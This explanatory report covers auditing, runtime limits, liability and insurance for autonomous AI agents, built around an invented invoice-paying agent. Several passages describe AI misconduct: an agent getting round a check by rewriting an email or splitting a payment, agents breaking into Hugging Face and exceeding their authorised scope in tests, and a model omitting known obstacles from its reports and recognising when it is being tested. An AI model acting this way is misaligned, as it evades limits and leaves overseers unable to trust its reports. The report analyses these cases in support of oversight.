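# Auditing and enforcing rules for increasingly autonomous AI systems

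## What auditing and enforcement mean for an AI system that acts on its own

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions such as sending messages, editing files, querying databases or making payments. Auditing an agent means reconstructing what it did, checking that against rules and assigning responsibility for any breach. Enforcement means blocking actions that would break a rule or attaching consequences to breaches. Both practices are much older than AI, but with an agent, a long series of actions can take effect before a person looks at any of them.

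Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* lists the features most often cited in existing definitions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and identifies four properties: autonomy, a causal effect on the environment, complexity of goals, and generality across tasks. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed criteria they could check for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products. Among other things, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and have write access to a computer. They explain that the difference between agents and chatbots matters because a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

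### An agent that pays invoices

Consider an invented company whose AI agent pays its suppliers. All the figures are illustrative. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and sends transfers through the company's bank. It makes 1,000 payments each working day, averaging $500, or $500,000 a day in total. The company has set three rules:

- The agent must pay only suppliers on an approved list.
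- It must obtain a person's approval for any payment above $10,000.
- It must never act on changed bank details without a call-back check, in which an employee phones the supplier on a number the company already held.

One action in 1,000 breaks a rule, or about one breach a day if each payment counts as one action. The breach might be a small payment to a supplier whose approval lapsed last week, or payment of the year's largest invoice to a thief who had emailed new bank details. The second is a tail loss, a rare and very large loss that is hard to see in an average.

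The task is realistic. Fintech News Singapore, reporting on government guidance for AI agents, says they can update databases, process transactions and make payments.

### Autonomy and the power to act

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes it from agency, the power of the actions open to the agent, which the paper ties to the tools the agent can use. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can call a calculator but cannot browse the web. If it runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums without supervision, it has high autonomy and very little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

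Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar distinction between an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions worth millions. They score an agent's impact by combining how much it can change with the kind of environment it works in. An agent that can only observe scores zero in every environment. Their environment categories do not suit office work perfectly, though. An environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated" by people who carry out what the system suggests, and a bank transfer that software sends by itself fits none of these categories.

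A scale from Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, fits the invoice agent better. It has five steps:

1. reasoning over material that someone supplies;
2. using safe local tools;
3. reading external sources;
4. writing to outside systems in ways that are cheap to reverse, such as drafts;
5. writing to them in ways that are costly to undo.

Payments are on the top step. If the invoice agent only drafted transfers for a clerk to release, it would be one step lower. Adding an approval to the existing version would not lower it, because Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it, and a transfer is no easier to recover once someone has approved it.

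Their example of high autonomy with little power is a monitor that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It may get a law wrong, and someone may rely on the mistake, but it cannot alter any official record. Safin and Balta argue that autonomy and power are linked in practice. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent's power has to shrink to what the model can handle reliably. They illustrate this with curves they describe as a sketch, not a measured relationship. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also reject full autonomy as a goal unless, among other conditions, the system's effects are wholly contained. The same concern underlies least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its task requires.

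### The five levels of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised decades ago for operating undersea vehicles remotely. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. For AI agents, the framework adopts five levels from Feng and colleagues, which describe the role left to the user.

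| Level | User's role | How the work divides | Control the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and carry out the work together | Either can hand over control, and both can see progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
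| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only for obstacles and consequential actions | Approval requests, under conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch the logs | An emergency off switch |

The invoice agent is at Level 4 because it stops for approval on payments above $10,000. A day's payments total $500,000, so fewer than 50 of them can be above that threshold. The other payments, more than 950, need no approval and go out with no person involved unless a supplier's bank details have changed. For most of its actions, then, the agent operates much as it would at Level 5. If the company dropped the approval and call-back rules and kept only a log and an off switch, the whole system would be at Level 5, even though the model and its access to the bank would be the same. This is the main argument of Feng and colleagues, who say that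 autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from how capable the agent is.

Their scale defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. This matters for accountability because a low level on the scale does not guarantee that a person is involved.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, proposes an alternative five-level scale that combines user control with the breadth of the agent's tasks and its access to outside systems. That may suit a court that wants one overall measure, but no one can tell from a single number whether an agent rates highly because nobody supervises it or because its tools are dangerous, and those problems need different remedies.

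Products already span the whole range. Staufer and colleagues put chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 to 5. On business platforms, a person usually configures the agent at Level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

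These ratings seem to conflict with *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which repeats an earlier claim that fully autonomous agents are "not yet in operation". The two sources probably define full autonomy differently. An agent in a narrow workflow can qualify for Level 5 because the user has no way to step in, even if it could not manage every task alone. Staufer and colleagues also based the ratings on public documents and demonstrations, without testing the products' behaviour.

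Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a chosen success rate, the tester allows approvals, then feedback, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least human involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This test doesn't fit their own definition well, because an agent able to pass unaided would rate Level 5 even if its design made it ask permission at every step. For the invoice agent, the settings and the record of who approved what would be better evidence of its level.

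### Accountability, auditability and audit

Suppose a supplier complains that its money went to the wrong account. Somebody has to find out whether the agent followed the call-back rule and, if it did not, who is responsible for the breach. Accountability means that someone can establish both. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from auditability, which means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for accountability, and from an audit, which uses that evidence to reach a verdict.

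Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice. If a call-back check left no record, even an excellent auditor may be unable to tell whether it happened. The law can sometimes make a party pay without proof of carelessness, as Interface points out, but the supplier would still have to show that the agent caused the loss.

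Much of the evidence comes from the trace, the ordered record of an agent's actions, inputs, results and approvals during a task. A trace is more convincing if it is tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later changes to it. Nian and colleagues make this one of their five conditions for auditability.

Enforceability, by contrast, is the degree to which someone can make a rule hold, by blocking a breach or attaching consequences to it. The company might have a perfect trace of every payment to an unapproved supplier but no way to stop the next one.

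An audit of an agent's conduct also differs from an audit of the company behind it, and a buyer who has only one should know which it is. Nian and colleagues find that established AI audit frameworks mostly examine development processes, governance structures and the properties of models. Such a review can establish that the developer tests its products and has competent people in charge, but not whether a particular $12,000 payment had approval. An audit of conduct can establish that, though it may reveal little about why the developer released an agent that skips approvals.

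Companies publish far more of the first kind. Staufer and colleagues found that companies offering business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security, and only 5 of the 30 products surveyed had no documented compliance standard. But 25 had no published internal safety results, and the researchers found documentation of third-party testing for only 3. Some developers may test without publishing the results, and the developers of only 4 products gave the researchers substantive comments. Suppliers and insurers, however, have to work from the same public record.

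### Who is involved

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. There may be more than one, since many companies build agents on models made by others. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to the organisation's systems, here the company paying the invoices. The user might be a clerk in that company's accounts department.

Suppliers are affected third parties. If the agent sends a payment meant for a supplier to a thief, the supplier may wait weeks for its money, although it had no say in the decision to use an agent. That delay is an externality, a harm that an activity causes to people who had no part in deciding on it.

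Three more parties judge the system from outside. An auditor examines the evidence, a regulator sets and enforces public rules, and an insurer covers some of the losses for a premium. Because the insurer covers losses, it has a reason to care how often the agent breaks a rule.

When so many parties are involved, it can be unclear who is responsible, which Interface discusses as the "many hands" problem. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. The platform cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Agents may also pass work to other agents. The invoice agent, for example, might hand a scanned document to a second agent, which calls an outside service to read it. The delegation chain is the sequence of people, agents and tools through which authority for an action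 passed. An auditor who sees only the last link may blame the wrong party. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry says that humans are ultimately accountable. This principle rules out blaming the software but does not identify which humans are accountable.

### Before, during and after

A rule can take effect before deployment, during execution or afterwards. Nian and colleagues call the corresponding mechanisms detect, enforce and recover, and argue that in practice none of the three is enough on its own, because each has access to information the others lack.

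Before deployment, a reviewer can read the agent's code and settings. The reviewer might find that the payment tool has no place for an approval, or that nothing logs changes to bank details, but cannot tell from the code and settings how the agent will behave on a real invoice.

In runtime enforcement, software checks each action against the rules before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. This can prevent a loss and produce a record at the same time, but only for actions that pass through the software. If an employee logs in to the bank directly and sends a transfer, the software doesn't check the transfer.

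Afterwards, an auditor can gather evidence from the company, the bank and the supplier, and take as long as necessary. But by then the money has moved, and the auditor cannot recover evidence that no system recorded.

The company's three rules depend on these moments to different degrees. The company can enforce much of the supplier rule before deployment by giving the agent a payment tool that accepts only listed accounts, although someone must keep the list up to date. It can check the $10,000 rule during execution, since the amount is known before the money leaves. The call-back rule is harder to enforce because the call happens on the telephone, outside the software. A runtime check can confirm that an employee ticked a box to report the call. To find out whether the employee made the call, an auditor would have to compare the entry with the phone records or ask the supplier.

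## How rising autonomy changes the value of audits and enforceable rules

A clerk who approves a payment before the invoice agent sends it does two jobs. The clerk can refuse the payment, and can later tell an auditor the supplier, amount and account number they saw. A clerk who approves every request out of habit does neither job well, but the company has still made someone responsible for both.

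If a company stops requiring human approval for an AI system's payments, it loses both the chance to stop a payment and a person who saw what the system did. A limit built into the payment software can stop payments, and a trace can record the system's actions. The company needs both, and it relies on them more as the number of unreviewed actions grows.

### The chance of at least one breach

Let p be the chance that a single action breaks a rule, and k the number of unreviewed actions. The chance that all k actions follow the rules is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the invoice agent, the illustrative breach rate is one in 1,000, so p is 0.001.

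| Unreviewed payments | Chance of at least one breach | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 (about a day) | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 (about a week) | 99.3% | 5 |

An agent that looks very safe on any one payment will almost certainly break a rule within a week. If a clerk reviewed every payment and caught nine breaches in ten, the chance of a breach getting through on a given day would drop from 63% to 9.5%.

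The formula treats breaches as independent, but errors often come in clusters, because an agent that misreads one supplier's invoices is likely to misread the next one too. If payments go wrong in groups of ten at the same average rate, the chance of any breach in a day falls from 63% to 9.5%, but any day with a breach has at least ten, so the tail loss is worse. The rate may also change, since a thief whose false invoice succeeds has a strong incentive to send another.

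### The loss that builds up before discovery

Counting breaches is only half of the calculation, because some keep costing money until someone notices them. A simple model of the company's exposure is:

Expected loss per day = N × p × (A + R × D)

Here N is the number of unreviewed actions per day and p is the breach rate. A is the immediate loss from a breach, R is the added loss for each further day it goes unnoticed, and D is the number of days until discovery.

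Suppose a thief emails the agent new bank details for a supplier, and the agent saves them to the supplier's record without a call-back check. The supplier normally receives ten $500 payments a day (illustrative figures), so the thief collects $5,000 a day. The company loses about $5,000 if it compares its payments with suppliers' statements every evening, but it can lose $100,000 over 20 working days if it compares them once a month.

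Each safeguard changes a different part of the formula. Human approval reduces N, and a faster audit reduces D. A prior limit can reduce p by blocking breaches, or it can cap A and R, such as by restricting how much one supplier may receive in a day. Finding breaches one day sooner saves N × p × R for each day of operation. If the number of unreviewed actions doubles and nothing else changes, the faster audit is therefore worth twice as much. The value of a limit grows in the same way, so both become more valuable as rising autonomy increases the number of unreviewed actions.

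Nian and colleagues call D "audit detection latency", the time from a violation to a finding. They treat it as a measure of an audit's quality rather than a condition of auditability, so a system can meet all five of their conditions even if its auditors take months to find a violation. A company losing $5,000 a day would want to know the delay as well as whether the system is auditable.

Delays in checking an agent's work can be long even when people use it regularly. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 working sessions with coding agents. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). When a later session reused a file from an earlier one, the median gap was 8.8 days. A mistake could remain in the file that long because nobody had a reason to open it. The sample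 is small and covers only one kind of work. Unchecked edits are also often correct, so the rate of missing checks is weak evidence of how often the agents were wrong.

### When an audit is enough

An audit can be enough on its own when the harm is reversible, repeated and traceable.

If the agent pays $300 to a supplier whose approval lapsed last week, the company loses little by finding out on Friday, because it can still renew the approval or ask for the money back.

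Repetition makes a fault easier to catch because auditors usually check only a sample. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of every 1,000 payments at random. The auditor has a 5% chance of catching a single wrong payment. If the thief's account receives ten wrong payments a day, the auditor has about a 40% chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 99.4% chance within ten days. Sampling is therefore much better at finding persistent faults than rare, isolated ones.

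Auditors must also be able to trace the harm to a specific action and to whoever is responsible for it. Otherwise they may find that money is missing without changing anyone's behaviour.

An audit is much less useful when the harm is irreversible. If the agent pays the year's largest invoice, say $200,000, to a thief who withdraws the money within the hour, then A is $200,000, R is zero, and reducing D saves nothing. Only a limit applied before the transfer could have prevented this theft, though the auditor may help prevent the next one.

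Harm that builds up very fast creates the same difficulty, even when each action is small. The invoice agent sends about two payments a minute over an eight-hour day. If a fault affects all of them and an employee takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the agent sends about 20 more payments, worth $10,000 in total. An agent that worked through the whole day's queue in those ten minutes would send $500,000. An off switch is a prior limit only on actions the agent has not yet taken when someone presses it.

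The company can sometimes make an otherwise irreversible harm reversible by setting a prior limit that gives an audit time to catch the problem. For example, if it holds every payment to a new account for two days, an audit each evening can find a false account while the money is still recoverable.

Limits need audits too, because an agent can satisfy a limit and still break the rule behind it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then sends it with a person's approval. If the record includes only the sent email, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or got round it on the second attempt. In the invoice example, the software might block a $12,000 payment for lack of approval, and the agent might then send two payments of $6,000. Each is below the threshold, so a check on single payments lets both through.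 An auditor who sees the blocked attempt and the two payments together can recognise the breach, and the company can then apply the limit to the total paid on each invoice.

### Do better models solve the problem?

If better AI systems break fewer rules, p falls and so does every loss in the model. But a company that trusts its agent more will probably also give it more to do, so audits and limits may not matter less over time.

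Suppose a model's breach rate falls tenfold, from one in 1,000 actions to one in 10,000, while its unreviewed actions rise a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000 a day. Expected breaches rise from one a day to ten, even though the model is ten times more reliable. If the loss per breach stays the same, expected losses also rise tenfold.

The objection holds if the breach rate falls by a larger factor than the growth in unreviewed actions multiplied by the growth in loss per breach. If the breach rate falls tenfold while unreviewed actions triple and the loss per breach doubles, exposure drops by 40%. If the loss per breach quadruples instead, exposure rises by 20%.

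The objection may well hold for a single company paying its suppliers. The number of invoices is limited by what the company buys, and more than 950 of its 1,000 daily payments already go out without approval, so removing the approval rule would add at most about 5% to N. But a clerk would no longer approve payments above $10,000, so the typical breach could cost far more. A hundredfold rise in actions is more plausible when the company also lets agents negotiate orders and manage stock, or when many companies adopt agents at once.

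Whether to judge an agent by its total breaches or its breach rate depends on the losses involved. An agent that makes a hundred times as many payments with ten times as many breaches is safer per payment. The rate is a reasonable measure if the losses are small and the company compensates everyone affected. It is a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt a supplier, because 99,990 correct payments to other firms do not make up for that loss.

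### Evidence that agents are working alone for longer

Most of the evidence on how much agents can do unaided comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half of the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The 50% horizon is where the curve crosses 50%, and a stricter version uses 80%.

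Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved most of the available tasks.

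Equal gains on the chart may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

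METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The invoice agent needs both kinds of ability. Software can check whether a supplier is on the approved list, but noticing that an email about new bank details seems wrong takes judgment.

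These horizons show why companies might be willing to leave agents alone for longer, which increases k, but none of them measures the breach rate. A model that succeeds half of the time is far from one that breaks a rule once in 1,000 actions. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimated that measuring even a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

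Records of actual use are more direct evidence, and they also show autonomy rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the unaided success rate of the agents its own researchers use rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agent work per researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of continuous work each day. More than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October.

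At 5.7 agent-days, each researcher is responsible for about 46 hours of agent work every day, more than anyone could watch in full. Use can also grow faster than reliability. The failure rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%, while the amount of agent work rose elevenfold. If both changes covered the same months and the mix of tasks stayed the same, the amount of failed work would have risen about eightfold. The mix may well have changed, as OpenAI warns, and failing at a task is different from breaking a rule. Still, these figures are evidence against the objection that better models will reduce the need for audits.

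The trend is less dramatic outside the heaviest users. Khan and Kumar K S counted 20,577 tool executions in 2,336 episodes in which people gave work to agents, or about nine per episode. At a breach rate of one in 1,000 actions, nine unreviewed actions carry a 0.9% chance of a breach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data for a report published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays the report's finding that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, with signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

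In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the time-horizon charts greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He uses company data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections based on METR's measure are 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI. Some of the gap may arise because experts who know the work finish it faster than the general programmers behind METR's timings, but Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain fully. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of agents completing months of work, but not a reason for a company to relax its checks, since agents that are reliable only on tasks of up to 16 minutes are already running for many hours a day.

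### Does a more capable model keep to the rules?

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is authorized to act on. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra did so in 0% of cases.

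That is a large improvement on a relevant behaviour, although OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own model. The strength of the evidence from a score of zero also depends on the number of trials. To be 95% confident that a breach rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a breach. After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean 30 breaches a day for the invoice agent if its work were as difficult as the test.

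The improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests supplied the evidence, and withholding the model acted as a prior limit, the earliest one available. OpenAI made this decision itself, so the case shows that a developer can enforce such a limit on itself, but not what would happen if a developer preferred to release.

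OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, which found the model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer and users intend. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in actual use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz considers it extremely intelligent but prone to drifting beyond what the user asked for. His judgment is based partly on users' reactions and should count for less than a controlled test.

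The results from these three versions show that a deployer should measure the breach rate again after each update, instead of relying on an older result to relax any limit. Three versions from one developer are too few to establish how capability and rule-following are related in general.

OpenAI's summary also says that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An invoice agent that did this might report that it had paid every supplier without mentioning that nobody had answered the call-back number. The company would find out only if it had a record that did not depend on the agent's account.

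## Why the risk of unconstrained autonomy goes unpriced, and how to price it

A company that adds a check to its AI agent pays the whole cost, but it may bear only part of the loss the check prevents. If it later removes the check, it keeps all the savings, while some of the extra risk falls on people who had no say in the decision. Autonomy therefore looks cheaper to the company than it is.

The invoice agent's losses over a year show how this happens (all figures are illustrative). One breach each working day, averaging $500, costs $125,000 over 250 days if nobody recovers the money. There is also a 10% chance each year that a thief diverts $5 million, the amount the agent pays out in ten working days. That raises the average annual loss by $500,000, to $625,000, although nine years out of ten pass without a diversion.

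Suppose the call-back checks cost $200,000 a year in staff time and would prevent any diversion. A company that bore the full expected loss of $500,000 a year would keep them, but one that bore only 30% would expect to lose $150,000 without the checks, so it would save $50,000 by dropping them. Other people would then lose an average of $350,000 a year.

### How losses reach other people

Contracts shift some of the loss from AI providers to their customers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a fault rather than the cost of the product itself. If a faulty model update led to the $5 million diversion, the developer might owe the company little. Two businesses can reasonably agree to this in exchange for a lower price, but the suppliers waiting for their money had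 no part in the agreement.

Strangers may also bear losses because suing is slow and expensive. The invoice agent is a fairly mild case because a company that pays a thief by mistake usually still owes the supplier. The supplier bears the delay, the work of chasing the payment and the risk that the company cannot pay twice. Other strangers have no contract. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes how Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. Wolf River alleges that Google's AI search summaries included a made-up lawsuit against it and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024. A loss that large is worth suing over, but a thousand people who each lost $200 would probably not sue.

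Some firms are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. If the invoice company has $1.5 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that in a $5 million diversion. Its expected loss is $150,000 a year, the 30% share in the example above, and unpaid suppliers and lenders bear the rest. Doubling its legal liability would not change its expected loss, because it already cannot pay the full amount. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

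Even a company that wants to account for the risk has few records to work from. If the yearly chance of a diversion is 10%, the company has a 35% chance of going ten years without one, so ten years without a diversion is weak evidence of safety. Court records are also little help in estimating how often an agent pays the wrong account. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025, but the categories it lists are patent infringement, copyright infringement and misuse of personal data.

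### How liability affects spending on checks

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds this problem into a model of an economy where AI can do most work cheaply. It argues that verification, the work of establishing that an agent did what people wanted, becomes the scarce resource. In the model, a firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a worker, and verifies the result when its verification budget allows. Verification costs more when errors take longer to appear, and less when the people checking are more experienced. The danger comes from tasks that are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify.

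The firm chooses how much to spend on verification by minimising:

Cost = C + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here C is spending on verification, L is the amount of work agents do, and s is the share the firm verifies, which rises with C. τ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. The most important term is ℓ, what the firm actually pays when unverified work goes wrong, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost reputation.

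The firm spends more on verification as ℓ or L rises, and less as τ rises. If ℓ is close to zero, spending falls to the minimum feasible level.

A simplified example with the invoice agent shows the effect. Suppose that checking a payment prevents any loss on it, and that checking a share s of all payments costs $400,000 × s² a year, because the company checks the easiest ones first. Without checks, the expected loss is $625,000.

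| Share of losses the company bears | Payments it checks | Spending on checks | Expected loss left, whoever bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | $244,000 | $137,000 |
| 30% | 23% | $22,000 | $479,000 |
| 0% | None | $0 | $625,000 |

The company that bears 30% of losses saves $222,000 on checks, but total losses rise by $342,000.

Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's verification produces tools and precedents that others can use, so each firm has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it. They also expect a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot distinguish carefully checked agents from reckless ones and so buy the cheaper product.

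The direction of these results is plausible, but the model is theoretical, and the part that links verification budgets to liability is only a sketch. Several of the model's assumptions matter for anyone who wants to use it.

Catalini and colleagues treat verification mainly as human work. Firms in their model can use AI to check AI, but the checker is assumed to share many of the agent's blind spots. These assumptions don't fit the invoice company's rule that suppliers must be on an approved list, because a simple database lookup costs almost nothing and doesn't share a language model's blind spots. They fit better when the check requires deciding whether an email about new bank details is suspicious.

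The model also works only if firms really face ℓ, which requires someone to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and collect the money. A firm cannot pay more than its assets, so ℓ stops rising once the harm exceeds them. Catalini and colleagues also acknowledge that some errors cannot be verified at any budget. Higher liability cannot make those errors verifiable, though it might lead the firm to use the agent less.

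Finally, near-zero liability is unrealistic for many business uses. The invoice company loses its own money when its agent pays a thief, so it would check some payments even if nobody could sue it. The model is more useful for harms that fall mostly on outsiders.

### What civil liability can recover

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) examines the legal claims a harmed person could bring under US law. Negligence requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. Product liability can apply to a defective product even if no one was careless. Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts could extend this rule to AI agents. The invoice company would then be responsible for its agent's mistakes much as it is for a clerk's.

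They propose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for some AI harms, and compulsory insurance for some uses. Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem because the insurer can pay when the company cannot, and the company has to pay the premium before anything goes wrong. It works only if an insurer will sell the policy. For catastrophes too large to insure, they favour wider use of punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss.

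The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. An individual generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so if a state misses the deadline, claimants there may have to rely on older rules. States can also differ on some points, including whether a manufacturer can escape liability because nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

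The directive discourages manufacturers from withholding evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

Suppose a homeowner claims that an AI agent controlling the heating caused $80,000 of damage, and has a 20% chance of winning without the agent's trace. The developer then expects to pay $16,000. If refusing to disclose the trace raises the homeowner's chance to 80%, the expected payment rises by $48,000 to $64,000. This gives the developer a reason to disclose the trace, unless it would hurt the developer's case even more.

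The duty covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so it could seem to reward a developer that records nothing. The directive partly closes this gap with another presumption. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer that kept no records would then struggle to rebut the claim.

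The directive also prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to the injured person. But it would not help the invoice company's suppliers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use professionally. The directive does not cover a purely financial loss, such as a missing payment. A company that only uses an agent is not normally a manufacturer, though it can become one by substantially modifying the product. Regulators may fine companies for conduct that the directive does not cover, but those fines do not compensate suppliers.

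### What insurers cover in late 2026

Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies often covered AI losses only because they did not exclude AI. Insurers call this silent coverage and have begun to withdraw it.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, the basic cover for claims by injured outsiders. According to Insurance Journal, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. A narrower version excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third concerns products and completed work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained machine-learning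 system able to create "content or responses" and so would include most AI agents.

According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. It is written for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. Wording this broad may backfire. The definition of AI also covers predictive text, so policyholders could argue that the exclusion is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer.

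It is unclear how many policies contain such exclusions. One of the people who wrote the standard forms told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AI Central reports that the insurer AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market where most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. A company with such a policy may not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

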